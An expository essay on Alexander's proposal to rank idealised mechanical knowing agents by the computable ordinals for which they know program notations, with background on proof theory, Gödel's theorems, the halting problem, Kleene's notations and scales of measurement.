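# Comparing the intelligence of agents by what they can formally prove

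## What formal proof, ordinals and rankings are

Several proposals in logic and in the theory of artificial intelligence compare agents by what they can prove, or know, about computer programs. The agents are idealised reasoners that only produce mathematical statements. In the most developed of these proposals, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) assigns each agent a number from a sequence that continues past all the finite numbers, based on which programs the agent knows to have a certain property. Other measures score what a system does. The Legg-Hutter measure, for example, adds up the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Alexander instead removes the environment and imagines the agent in an empty room with "nothing else to do but enumerate theorems all day".

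If two such agents, A and B, each list theorems forever, it is hard to say what would make B more intelligent. Counting theorems does not help, since both lists are infinite. Speed does not help much either, because each agent eventually reaches everything on its list. Even if B's list contains everything on A's and more, B is not necessarily more intelligent, because it could achieve this by listing every statement, including false ones. Each agent might also list something the other never does. To compare them further, we need to know what such lists can contain and what sort of comparison we want.

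### Theories, proofs and programs

The statements on the lists belong to a formal language, whose grammar is exact enough for a machine to check. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (Freund, 2023) explains that "correct proof" also has a precise mathematical definition for such a language. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything that follows from them by logic.

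The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers. It has a few axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. Induction supplies one axiom for each property that the language can express, so there are infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given statement is one of them is routine (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*).

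A program here is a finite text that a computer with unlimited time and memory carries out. A set is computably enumerable if some program can list its members one after another, possibly without ever finishing. The theorems of Peano arithmetic form such a set. A program can list them by going through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, checking whether each string is a proof, and printing the last line of each proof it finds. Agent A can be this program, and a similar program works for every other theory.

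Freund shows that the usual systems of logical rules prove exactly the statements that hold under every interpretation of their symbols, so the choice among them doesn't affect what can be proved. Two patient agents who reason by such rules can therefore differ only in their axioms.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true; an agent with this property is called truthful. A sound theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language, so comparing theories by the size of their lists of theorems would put it at the top. The proposals therefore generally begin by assuming that the agents are truthful.

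### What theories and programs cannot do

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems limit what any agent of this kind can list. The first theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that every consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it neither proves nor refutes. The second is that no such theory proves its own consistency.

These theorems allow a first comparison between two agents. Agent A lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic. Agent B starts from the same axioms plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which mathematicians overwhelmingly accept as true. B then lists everything A lists, and also this truth, which A never lists. Both theorems also apply to B's theory, so another agent can surpass B in the same way, and this can continue without end.

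The truth that A cannot prove can still be proved in other systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that provability is always relative to a particular system, and that any statement becomes provable once it is adopted as an axiom. B is ahead of A only because it has adopted one more axiom.

The second theorem also shows that axioms can be consistent without being sound. Peano arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, so one can add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without producing a contradiction. An agent that uses these axioms will never contradict itself, but it will list a false statement.

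The halting problem is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs for ever, and no program can do this correctly in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the term nor the familiar argument in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the result. Turing designed his machines to run for ever. He proved that no program can tell whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem that translates easily into the halting problem. In 1952 Stephen Kleene published the argument that textbooks now use, and in 1958 Martin Davis published the name.

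A program can list all the programs that stop by running every program a little at a time, in turns, and printing the name of each one that finishes. But no program can list all and only the programs that never stop. If one could, we could find out whether any given program stops by waiting to see which of the two lists it appeared on, and that would solve the halting problem.

A sound theory cannot prove every true statement of the form "this program never stops", because its theorems would then give a list of exactly the programs that never stop, and no program can produce that list. Statements that a program does stop are much easier to prove, because a record of the finished run is a proof, and even very weak systems of arithmetic can reproduce it. So truthful agents with a minimum of arithmetic all prove that the same programs stop, but they can differ in which programs they prove run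 for ever.

### Ordinals

Ordinals are numbers for positions in a line. The first are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all of these and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The next ordinal after that whole series is ω · 2. The multiples ω · 2, ω · 3, ω · 4 and so on lead up to ω², and the powers ω², ω³, ω⁴ and so on lead up to ω^ω. The limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on is ε₀ (epsilon-zero), the smallest ordinal α that satisfies ω^α = α.

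All of this can be done with just the ordinary whole numbers. If 0 moves to the back of the line, so that the order is 1, 2, 3, … and finally 0, the line has length ω + 1. If all the even numbers come first and all the odd numbers after them, it has length ω · 2. The pages of a work in infinitely many volumes, each with infinitely many pages, have length ω² when read in the usual order.

Any two ordinals below ε₀ can be compared mechanically. Each can be written uniquely as a sum of powers of ω, largest first, called its *Cantor normal form*. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) explains that two such expressions are compared in the same way as two numbers written in an ordinary base, starting with the highest power and moving to the next only if there is a tie. Thus ω² · 3 + ω · 6 is larger than ω² · 3 + ω · 5 + 1000.

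The most important property of ordinals here is that no sequence of them descends for ever. Every non-empty collection of ordinals has a least member, but the members of an endless descent would form a collection without one. For example, the first step down from ω² must land on some ω · a + b with a and b finite, such as ω · 5 + 1000. After at most a thousand more steps, the descent reaches ω · 5 or lower. Each time the finite part runs out, the next step must remove at least one copy of ω, though it can add any finite number, such as a trillion. This can happen at most five times, so the descent must end. Positive fractions, by contrast, can descend without end, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Alexander uses this difference to show that under a measure whose values are ordinals, there is no infinite sequence of agents in which each scores lower than the one before.

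Logicians use the same property to prove that a process must stop. For example, we can write 4 in base 2 as 2². We then change the base to 3, leave the exponent alone, and subtract 1, which gives 8. Next we write 8 in base 3, change the base to 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. This is a simple version of a Goodstein sequence. Replacing the base with ω in each of these expressions gives an ordinal.

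| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω² |
| 3 | 8 | 3 · 2 + 2 | ω · 2 + 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 · 2 + 1 | ω · 2 + 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 · 2 | ω · 2 |
| 6 | 11 | 6 + 5 | ω + 5 |
| 7 | 11 | 7 + 4 | ω + 4 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | ω |
| 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The numbers in the second column rise and then stay level for a while, with no sign of ending. But the ordinals go down at every step, so they have to reach 0, and the numbers do too (in this case at base 23). The argument works for any starting number, but Freund shows that a fragment of Peano arithmetic that allows induction only for simple properties does not prove that all these sequences end.

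Proof theory, the branch of logic that studies what follows from which axioms, measures a theory by an ordinal, which is the limit of the computable orderings that the theory proves to be free of endless descent. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (Beklemishev and Pakhomov, 2024) traces this measure to Gerhard Gentzen, whose work gives ε₀ for a version of Peano arithmetic with added variables for sets of numbers. One would hope that stronger theories have larger ordinals.

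### Orders, rankings and scales

Whether that hope makes sense depends on what a comparison should provide. The inclusion test from the beginning puts B ahead of A if B's list contains everything on A's list and more. This gives a partial order. It is transitive, so any agent ahead of B is also ahead of A, and two agents with different lists can't each be at or above the other. It can leave two agents uncompared when neither list contains the other.

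This happens even among truthful agents. Let a third agent, C, start from Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then so is B's theory. The axiom is true. B never lists it, because B already has the "if" part and would then prove its own theory consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. C never lists B's extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic is compatible with the claim that it is inconsistent, and under that claim C's axiom holds automatically because its "if" part is false. C's axioms therefore cannot rule out the claim. Each agent lists something the other does not, so inclusion does not rank B and C.

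A total order compares every pair of different things and puts one above the other. A ranking with ties also compares every pair but can put different things on the same level. *On inverse Goodstein sequences* (2023) calls such a ranking a linear preorder and defines it as a relation that is reflexive (everything is level with itself), transitive and connected (of any two things, at least one is at or below the other). The paper ranks written expressions for ordinals, and its ranking is a total order if no two expressions stand for the same ordinal.

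Any measure that assigns each agent an ordinal produces a ranking with ties. It therefore compares B and C, which could not be compared by inclusion, but only by ignoring part of what they know. Alexander expects the objection that one agent may be better in some ways and another in others, so that no single ranking fits them. He replies that the same is true of people, and psychologists still study IQ. This is a fair defence of having a measure, but it doesn't establish how much information the measure ignores.

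A theory's ordinal can leave out a considerable amount about what the theory can prove. Beklemishev and Pakhomov give an example from proof theory: on the most common definition, Peano arithmetic has the same ordinal as Peano arithmetic plus the statement that ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, is consistent. Yet the second theory proves that ZF is consistent, which is far beyond what the first can prove.

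A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the ranked items are. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by how you can change the numbers without losing the information they carry. On an *ordinal scale*, you can make any change that preserves order. His example is the hardness of minerals, where the numbers record only rank. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, so you can change only the unit and the zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. In the mathematical theory of measurement, the Celsius zero is arbitrary in principle (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Measurement in Science*). Where zero is fixed too, as with length, ratios have meaning, so one length can be "twice as much" as another.

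Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. He added that averages computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal. Ordinal numbers and ordinal scales have little in common beyond the name, but a measure of agents by ordinal numbers does seem to be an ordinal scale in his sense, at least until someone argues that its steps are equal. Ordinal arithmetic gives little support for that argument, because the effect of adding one item depends on where it is added. Adding an item to the end of a line of length ω makes the length ω + 1, while adding it to the front leaves the length at ω.

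### Three questions about a comparison

A measure whose values are ordinals can compare any two agents to which it assigns a value, though it may assign none to an agent that lists falsehoods. Inclusion leaves some pairs unranked, such as B and C.

*Can anyone find out the result?* A comparison may have a definite answer that no general method can find. Suppose A has listed a statement that a newcomer, D, has not. D may list it tomorrow, and watching D's output can never prove that it won't. Having D's program may not help either. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) treats the search for proofs as an infinite set of yes-or-no questions of the form "does this statement follow from these axioms?", and for many choices of axioms no algorithm answers them all. Particular pairs can still be settled by argument. The argument about A and B took only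 a few lines, but it assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent, a statement A itself never lists. Whether we can settle a comparison therefore depends partly on what we are willing to assume.

*Does the result track ability?* A comparison can meet the other two criteria and fail this one. Ranking agents by the length of their source code covers every pair and is quick to check, but hardly anyone would call it a measure of intelligence. Provability is a better candidate, since finding proofs is part of what able mathematicians do. But B overtook A because somebody added an axiom, and an agent that needs a century for each theorem ties with one that needs a second if they have the same axioms. Dean and Naibo take discovering proofs to be the hard and central part of settling open questions in mathematics, but a list of all the theorems an agent ever proves doesn't show how hard any of them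 was to find.

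## How an agent is given an ordinal for what it knows about programs

Alexander's measure applies to agents that are only sets of statements, so he first turns an ordinary agent, which observes and acts, into such a set through a thought experiment. Someone orders the agent to state every fact that it knows and can express in a certain formal language, and to do nothing else until further notice, then immediately cuts off all its senses. Alexander then treats the agent as the set of statements it would produce in this condition if it had forever.

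Isolating the agent fixes what it knows at one moment. If it could still observe the world, it would keep learning, and its list would partly depend on what happened during the experiment. The same agent might produce a different list a year later and so receive a different ordinal.

The language has a name for each whole number. Programs are finite texts, so we can number them all, and the names of numbers then serve as names of programs too. Apart from the usual logical vocabulary ("not", "if … then", "for every number"), the language has three special symbols:

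- W(x, y) means that x is among the outputs of program y.
- O(x) means that program x is an *ordinal notation*, a property defined below.
- K₁, K₂ and so on stand for knowledge, so K₅(φ) means that agent 5 knows the statement φ.

Alexander leaves out symbols for addition and multiplication to emphasise that his results don't depend on the self-referential sentences that Gödel built out of arithmetic.

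The agent may use any reasoning, as long as its conclusion can be expressed in the language. In Alexander's example, an agent remembers its mathematics professor saying that ε₀ is an ordinal, and it trusts the professor. It may therefore list O(n), where n is a standard notation for ε₀, but it doesn't list anything about the professor. A second agent may know that the first has learned this, and list the statement that the first agent knows O(n). If the second agent doesn't trust the first, it won't list O(n) itself.

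### What counts as knowing

Alexander's *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* defines knowledge for an idealised machine that understands English, obeys orders and never tires. The machine knows a statement if it would eventually list that statement when ordered to list all the statements it knows. Alexander argues that this definition is not circular, even though it uses the word "know", because what the machine lists depends on how the machine understands the word rather than on how we define it.

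He compares this to asking pocket calculators for 0⁰. Some display 1 and others display an error message. We could define "the 0⁰ of a calculator" as whatever it displays when we ask, and this would not be circular, because the calculator's response doesn't depend on our definition. The definition of knowledge also works for machines with very different internal designs. A definition of knowledge as the contents of a certain memory bank would not apply to a machine without that memory bank.

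This leaves the machine to decide what counts as knowledge. A machine that uses "know" for anything it finds likely will list its guesses. Alexander requires everything on the list to be true, which excludes a machine that guesses wrongly but not one that always guesses right.

For the list to have a usable structure, Alexander assumes three *axioms of knowledge*, which he takes from earlier work by the logician Timothy Carlson:

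1. The agent knows every logical truth, meaning every statement that holds under all interpretations of its symbols.
2. If the agent knows "if φ then ψ" and also knows φ, it knows ψ.
3. If the agent knows φ, then φ is true.

The first two axioms give *deductive closure*, meaning the agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Suppose the agent knows φ₁ and φ₂, and ψ follows from them. Then "if φ₁, then if φ₂, then ψ" is a logical truth, so the agent knows it by the first axiom, and two uses of the second axiom give ψ. The same argument works for any finite number of premises, and every proof uses only finitely many. The third axiom makes the agent truthful.

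Discussions of knowledge often include a fourth axiom, under which an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Alexander doesn't need this axiom for the measure.

He also requires the agent to be *mechanical*, meaning that some program can produce the same list. Any deterministic machine meets this requirement, because we could simulate it receiving the order and copy its output. A mechanical agent that satisfies the axioms is a theory in the usual sense, since its list can serve as its own set of axioms, and the theory is sound.

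Many agents would fail these conditions. Alexander imagines one that says 1 = 0 out of spite at losing its senses, one that says nothing, and one that lists φ and "if φ then ψ" but never lists ψ. He assigns ordinals only to agents that meet the conditions.

### The yes-or-no alternative

Under an alternative definition, which Alexander calls *quick-knowing*, the machine knows φ if it says yes when asked "Do you know φ?" Alexander argues that this definition would be worse, though it might seem simpler.

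Since the machine is deterministic, a program could work out its answer to every such question. The set of statements it quick-knows would therefore be computable, meaning that a program could decide, for any statement, whether it belongs to the set. A list gives us less, because a statement that hasn't appeared yet might still appear later.

Suppose a machine answers yes or no to every statement of arithmetic, and says yes only to true ones. Suppose also that it says yes to every axiom of Peano arithmetic, and that whenever it says yes to ψ and to "if ψ then φ", it says yes to φ. Proofs in Peano arithmetic need no other rule of inference, so the machine would say yes to every theorem. These theorems include "program M stops" for every M that stops. If M doesn't stop, the machine would say no, because the statement is false. The machine would therefore solve the halting problem, which is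 impossible.

So every machine that quick-knows only truths either fails to say yes to some axiom of Peano arithmetic or fails to draw some immediate conclusion. To prove this, Alexander considers the theorems to which the machine doesn't say yes and picks one, φ, with the shortest proof. If φ isn't an axiom, the last step of its proof derives it from two earlier lines, ψ and "if ψ then φ". Those lines have shorter proofs, so the machine says yes to both but not to φ, which we would hardly expect from an ideal reasoner.

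This argument assumes that the machine always answers. If it could run forever on a question, it could search its own list for φ and answer yes on finding it, so quick-knowing would be equivalent to listing. The yes-or-no definition is worse because it requires the machine to settle every question in a finite time, including questions that no program can settle.

### Programs that stand for ordinals

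The measure uses only the statements on the agent's list of the form "program P is an ordinal notation". Alexander (2020) explains in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* that he arrived at these notations by trying to capture the ability to write machines that can themselves write machines. "A program that prints programs" falls short, because the printed programs may not print anything useful. "A program that prints programs that print programs" has the same problem one step later, as does any longer phrase of this kind. He needed a notion X that means "a program that prints only members of X".

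He therefore defines the notations as the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs to the set exactly when all its outputs do. Each notation stands for the least ordinal greater than all the ordinals its outputs stand for.

The simplest example is the program `End`, which stops at once and prints nothing. It counts as a notation because it has no outputs that could fail to be notations. It stands for 0, the least ordinal, because it has no outputs whose ordinals it must exceed. The program `Print('End')` prints `End` and stops, so it stands for 1, the least ordinal greater than 0. Putting another `Print` around this gives a program for 2, and so on through the finite ordinals.

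To reach ω, we need a single program that prints all of these. Let L be the program that starts with the text `End` and loops forever, each time printing the current text and then wrapping it in another `Print`. Its outputs stand for 0, 1, 2 and so on, so L stands for the least ordinal greater than all the finite ones, which is ω.

| Program | Ordinals of its outputs | Its own ordinal |
|---|---|---|
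| `End` | none | 0 |
| `Print('End')` | 0 | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | 1 | 2 |
| L, the loop that starts from `End` | 0, 1, 2, … | ω |
| `Print` around the text of L | ω | ω + 1 |
| The same loop, starting from the text of L | ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, … | ω · 2 |
| A program that prints the loops for ω, ω · 2, ω · 3 and so on | ω, ω · 2, ω · 3, … | ω² |

The program for ω² works because each loop differs from the one before only in its starting text. The loop for ω · 2 starts from the text of the loop for ω, the loop for ω · 3 starts from the text of the loop for ω · 2, and so on. A short program can therefore repeatedly wrap the last text it printed in another loop.

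The word "smallest" in the definition excludes programs such as one that prints only its own text, which could be a notation only if it already were one. Equivalently, suppose we start from a program, move to one of its outputs, then to one of that program's outputs, and so on. The program is a notation exactly when every such path ends. The path from the program that prints itself never ends. From L, we can make the path as long as we like by first choosing a late enough output, but after that choice only finitely many steps remain.

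Knowing that a program is a notation therefore means knowing that a certain kind of descent always ends, and no general method can establish this. No program can even list all the notations and nothing else. If a program p did, all its outputs would be notations, so p would be a notation too. It would then have to print itself, which is impossible because its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

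### How this differs from Kleene's notations

Alexander's system simplifies one that Kleene published in 1938. Das and Pshenitsyn (2026), in *Wider systems for linear logic with fixed points*, give Kleene's definition, which uses numbers as notations and has three clauses:

- The number 1 stands for 0.
- If a stands for an ordinal α, then 2ᵃ stands for α + 1.
- If program number e computes an endless sequence of notations, each below the next in an ordering that Kleene defines alongside the notations, then 3 · 5ᵉ stands for the limit of their ordinals.

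The ordinals 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 thus have only one notation each, respectively 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65536. The ordinal ω has infinitely many notations. One comes from a program that computes the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and another from a program that computes only those for the even numbers. The choice of 2, 3 and 5 is arbitrary.

Alexander replaces the three clauses with one. His system still covers every ordinal that Kleene's does. For α + 1 we take a program that prints a notation for α, and for a limit we take a program that prints the whole sequence. But his notations carry less information than Kleene's. *Ordinal analysis of partial combinatory algebras* (2020) explains that we can compute from one of Kleene's notations whether the ordinal is a successor (one more than some other ordinal) or a limit, whether it is even or odd, and, if it is a successor, a notation for the ordinal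 just before it.

No program can always tell whether one of Alexander's notations stands for a successor or a limit ordinal. Take any program M, and let Q be a program that prints a notation for 0, then runs M one step at a time and prints a notation for the next finite ordinal after each step, stopping if M stops. All of Q's outputs are notations whether or not M stops, so Q is a notation too. Q stands for a finite successor ordinal if M stops, and for the limit ordinal ω if M runs for ever. A program that could tell finite ordinals, or successors, from limits could therefore be used to solve the halting problem.

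The loss may not matter much. *Computability on the space of countable ordinals* (2015) compares two similar ways of representing ordinals, one of which requires sequences to be strictly increasing. This requirement makes it possible to compute whether an ordinal is a limit, but the paper finds that definitions that treat limits as a separate case generally don't need it. Alexander's measure uses only the ordinal each notation stands for and doesn't treat limits separately.

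### The ordinal level

An agent's *ordinal level* is the least ordinal greater than every ordinal for which the agent knows some program to be a notation. Alexander calls this the agent's intelligence and notes that it resembles how proof theorists measure the strength of theories. An agent that knows of no notations has level 0.

Every mechanical agent that satisfies the axioms has such an ordinal, and it is a *computable ordinal*, meaning one that has a notation. Because the agent is mechanical, some program lists everything it knows. We can change this program so that it prints n for each statement of the form O(n) and skips all other statements. The outputs of the new program, e, are exactly the programs that the agent knows to be notations. Since the agent is truthful, they are all notations. A program whose outputs are all notations is itself a notation, so e is a notation. By definition,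 e stands for the least ordinal greater than the ordinals of all its outputs, which is the agent's level.

The proof requires the agent to be both truthful and mechanical. If the agent were not truthful, e might print a program that stands for no ordinal, and there would be nothing to compare. If the agent were not mechanical, there might be no program e. The level of an imaginary agent that knew every notation would be the least ordinal greater than all the computable ones. That ordinal has no notation, because a notation would make it computable, and it would then have to be greater than itself.

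The agent can't know that e is a notation. If it did, e would be among the outputs of e, and again e's ordinal would have to be greater than itself. So for every agent of this kind there is a true statement of the form O(e) that it never lists. Another agent that knew the first agent's code and trusted its knowledge could list this statement, which is the idea behind Alexander's main theorem.

Two simple agents illustrate the definition. The first, F, starts from the statements that the program for 0 in the table is a notation, that the program for 1 is a notation, and so on for every finite ordinal. F knows exactly what follows from these statements. The statements are all true, a program can list their consequences, and they don't imply that any other program is a notation. F therefore has notations for exactly the finite ordinals, and its level is ω. The second agent, G, starts from the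 same statements plus the statement that L is a notation. This gives G a notation for ω as well, so its level is ω + 1.

F knows of each output of L that it is a notation, but F has no way to combine these infinitely many facts. To conclude that L is a notation, F would have to know the general statement that *every* output of L is a notation, and also that a program is a notation if all its outputs are.

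In the abstract of his paper, Alexander describes the level as the *supremum* of the ordinals for which the agent knows notations, which means the least ordinal greater than or equal to all of them. Under that description, F and G would both have level ω, because ω is greater than or equal to everything on G's list, but the formal definition gives them different levels. Suppose G also knows, for every program p, that if p is a notation then so is the program that prints p and stops. G then knows notations for ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and its level rises to ω · 2. An agent with this extra knowledge never has a largest ordinal on its list, so the two descriptions agree.

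Alexander points out that an agent with a higher level need not know everything that an agent with a lower level knows. An agent H that starts only from the statement that L is a notation has level ω + 1, so it ranks above F, although H knows one notation and F knows infinitely many. An agent also need not know which ordinals it has notations for. If it knows only that the program Q above is a notation, its level is ω + 1 if M runs forever and finite if M stops, whether or not the agent can tell which.

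### Alexander's reasons for using ordinals

Alexander's main reason is that naming larger and larger ordinals seems to require abilities that belong to intelligence, such as finding patterns, generalising and inventing. Once we have a program for ω, we can add one `Print` after another to reach ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, but we will never reach ω · 2 this way. To get there, we have to notice the pattern and write a loop that does this for us. We can write further loops for ω · 3 and ω · 4, but to reach ω² we have to notice a new pattern. Alexander sets ω^ω and ε₀ as exercises and invites the reader to think of ways to go far beyond ε₀. He conjectures that each new jump requires strictly greater intelligence than the jumps before it.

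He also relates this to another open-ended task, finding computable functions that grow very fast. That task too seems to draw on much of the range of mathematical ability, and a standard method essentially reduces it to naming ordinals.

Alexander argues for the conjecture in his 2020 paper. If an agent used certain facts and techniques to find a notation, it could apply them again to the result, and then to the result of that. To reach an ordinal beyond all such repetitions, it needs a new fact or technique, and inventing one takes creativity.

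This is plausible for someone who works out the notations alone. But the ordinal level depends only on which notations an agent knows, not on how it came to know them, so someone else may have invented them. The agent that trusts its mathematics professor has a level of at least ε₀ + 1 without having invented anything. We can also build an agent that starts from a single statement, "program n is a notation", where n stands for any computable ordinal we choose.

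For his next reason, Alexander compares a measure of intelligence to a ladder. If many agents can reach the top rung, the ladder can't distinguish between them. A ladder with infinitely many rungs may still be too short if some agents can climb as high as they like. A good ladder has, for each agent, a rung that the agent can't reach.

In 2011, Bill Hibbard proposed an intelligence measure with infinitely many levels, but still too few to distinguish all agents. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) describes it as a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round both choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor tries to match the evader's choice, and the evader tries to avoid a match. The predictor learns an evader if it always matches it from some round onwards. Hibbard arranged evaders in levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, with higher levels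 allowing longer running times, and scored each predictor by the highest level at which it learns every evader. A predictor that learns every evader at every level scores ∞. Alexander notes that many agents can do this, and Hibbard's measure gives them all the same score.

This can't happen with the ordinal level, because the existence proof shows that each agent's level is a computable ordinal, and the agent has no notation for that ordinal or any larger one. Knowing that no agent can list all the notations wouldn't be enough to show this, because many programs stand for the same ordinal, so an agent might miss some notations without missing any ordinals.

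The ladder only partly avoids a common problem with using IQ tests on machines, which is that for any given test someone can design an otherwise unintelligent program that excels at it. Alexander says the ladder avoids this problem, and it is true that no program can climb the whole ladder. But for any rung, we can build an agent that reaches it and knows almost nothing else.

The last reason is about endless sequences in which each agent is significantly more intelligent than the one before. Alexander sees no reason why such a sequence must eventually overtake every other agent. He imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing better and better sub-agents, while deliberately keeping each one less intelligent than itself.

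If intelligence were a natural number, this would be impossible. There are only 1000 scores below 1000 (counting 0), so a master with a score of 1000 could not have an endless series of sub-agents with different, lower scores. With ordinals, the sub-agents can have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on while the master has level ω, or levels ω, ω · 2, ω · 3 and so on while the master has level ω².

Real numbers are a less clear case. Alexander says that they also rule out the master agent if a significant improvement always raises the score by at least 1. This is because real numbers have the *Archimedean property*: if we add any positive amount to itself often enough, the total exceeds any number we choose. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) generalises this property and argues that real numbers can't accurately measure structures that lack it.

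The argument rules out natural numbers, but it rules out real numbers only for someone who thinks the distances between scores mean something. Scores of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on rise for ever without reaching 1, so a master with a score of 1 stays ahead of all its sub-agents. Because there are no more computable ordinals than there are programs, every computable ordinal can be given a fraction so that larger ordinals always get larger fractions. If the measure is only an ordinal scale in Stevens's sense, where only the order has meaning, these fractions would carry the same information as the ordinals.

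None of these reasons shows that intelligence forms a single line, and Alexander thinks it probably doesn't. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes between realists, who think intelligence is one universal capacity that we can measure in every system, and pluralists, who think it is many capacities that depend on context and don't reduce to one measure. Alexander's remarks place him closer to the pluralists, even though his measure puts all its agents in one line.

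Alexander compares his measure to IQ, but psychologists can check whether IQ scores correlate with other things people do, such as how well they learn at school. An idealised agent in an empty room only lists statements, so its ordinal can't be checked in this way. Alexander accepts that an agent could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals, and says that a name like "mathematical-knowledge-level" might fit the measure better than "intelligence". Even this name is rather broad for a number that depends only on which programs an agent knows to be notations.

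## What a higher ordinal does and does not show

If agent A has a higher ordinal level than agent B, then A knows a notation for an ordinal larger than every ordinal B knows a notation for. This is because an agent's level is the least ordinal above all the ordinals it has notations for. If all of A's ordinals were below B's level, A's level could not be higher than B's. Of any two different ordinals, one is larger, so any two agents that meet Alexander's conditions either tie or differ in this way.

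The comparison guarantees nothing else. B may know far more than A about other matters, including which programs run for ever.

### Working out the comparison

No program can always work out which of two agents has the higher level. Alexander doesn't discuss this, but we can show it with a short argument. The agent F has level ω. The agent G knows everything F knows and also knows that L, the looping program for ω, is a notation, so G has level ω + 1. For any program M, we can build an agent A that lists everything F knows while running M in the background. If M stops, A also lists the statement that L is a notation and everything that follows from it.

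A meets Alexander's conditions whether or not M stops. It knows exactly what F knows if M runs forever, and exactly what G knows if M stops. So A ranks above F if and only if M stops, which means a program that could compare any two agents would solve the halting problem. The same argument works with any agent B of level β in place of F. Alexander's existence proof supplies a notation for β, so A can start from B's knowledge and add the statement about this notation if M stops.

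Even with unlimited time, no program can list exactly the pairs of agents in which the first ranks above the second. G ranks above A if M runs for ever and ties with A if M stops, so we could use such a program to list exactly the programs that never stop, and no program can do that.

We can compare F with G because we built both and know what is on their lists. For an agent we didn't build, a lower bound on its level is easier to find than an upper bound. Once a truthful agent lists a notation we recognise, we know its level is above the ordinal which that notation denotes. But to show that its level is no higher than some ordinal, we have to prove something about every statement it will ever list. Logicians have done this for many theories, one at a time.

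### The ordinal of Peano arithmetic

The best-known case is Peano arithmetic (PA). *Transfinite induction* up to an ordinal α is like ordinary induction on the whole numbers, but it covers all the ordinals below α. If a property holds for an ordinal whenever it holds for all smaller ones, then it holds for every ordinal below α. This principle can be stated in PA for ordinals written in Cantor normal form, because the written expressions can be coded as numbers.

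If PA proves transfinite induction up to α for every property expressible in its language, it can also prove such induction up to ω^α. Starting from ω, this gives ω^ω, then ω^(ω^ω), and so on. Each proof is finite, so it can take only finitely many of these steps, and this method never reaches their limit, ε₀.

Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic from transfinite induction up to ε₀, together with principles that nearly everyone accepts as finitary. Since PA can't prove its own consistency, no method available in PA can prove that induction. This is why the version of PA with variables for sets of numbers has ε₀ as its proof-theoretic ordinal.

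Ordinal analysis grew out of this proof, and researchers have since applied it to many theories of arithmetic and some of set theory. Walsh notes that they have not managed this for full second-order arithmetic, a theory of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers that is much weaker than the set theory ZF. If everything ZF proves about programs and notations is true, an agent that knows exactly those things has a definite level, but nobody has worked it out the way Gentzen worked out ε₀.

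### Truths that leave the ordinal unchanged

PA's ordinal stays at ε₀ when we add the axiom that ZF is consistent. Beklemishev and Pakhomov give the general rule. A theory's ordinal doesn't change when we add a true axiom of the form "there is a set of numbers with a given arithmetical property". Every true statement of ordinary arithmetic is equivalent to an axiom of this form, because we can put "there is a set of numbers such that" in front of the statement and never refer to the set again. So adding a truth of ordinary arithmetic as an axiom never raises the ordinal, however hard that truth was to discover.

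Alexander's level has much the same limitation, and his notations make it fairly easy to see why. Suppose an agent knows that ZF is consistent and uses this to work out that a program P is a notation. Let P′ be a copy of P that searches for a contradiction in ZF for one step before printing anything. Each output of P′ runs this search for two steps, each output of those outputs runs it for three, and so on. Any program that finds a contradiction prints nothing.

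If ZF is consistent, the checks never find anything, so P′ stands for the same ordinal as P. But an agent can know that P′ is a notation without knowing that ZF is consistent, by considering both cases:

- If ZF is consistent, P is a notation and P′ behaves just like it.
- If ZF is inconsistent, the search succeeds after some number of steps, say 1000, and no path of outputs from P′ can be longer than that.

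In either case, every path ends, so P′ is a notation. Learning that ZF is consistent therefore doesn't change the level of an agent that understands programs and notations well enough to follow this reasoning.

### A single memorised fact

An agent's level can also rise a great deal when it learns very little. Let Z be the agent that knows what ZF proves about programs and notations, and suppose all of it is true. Alexander's existence proof gives a notation, e, for Z's level. An agent N that knows what PA proves, plus the single statement that e is a notation, ranks above Z.

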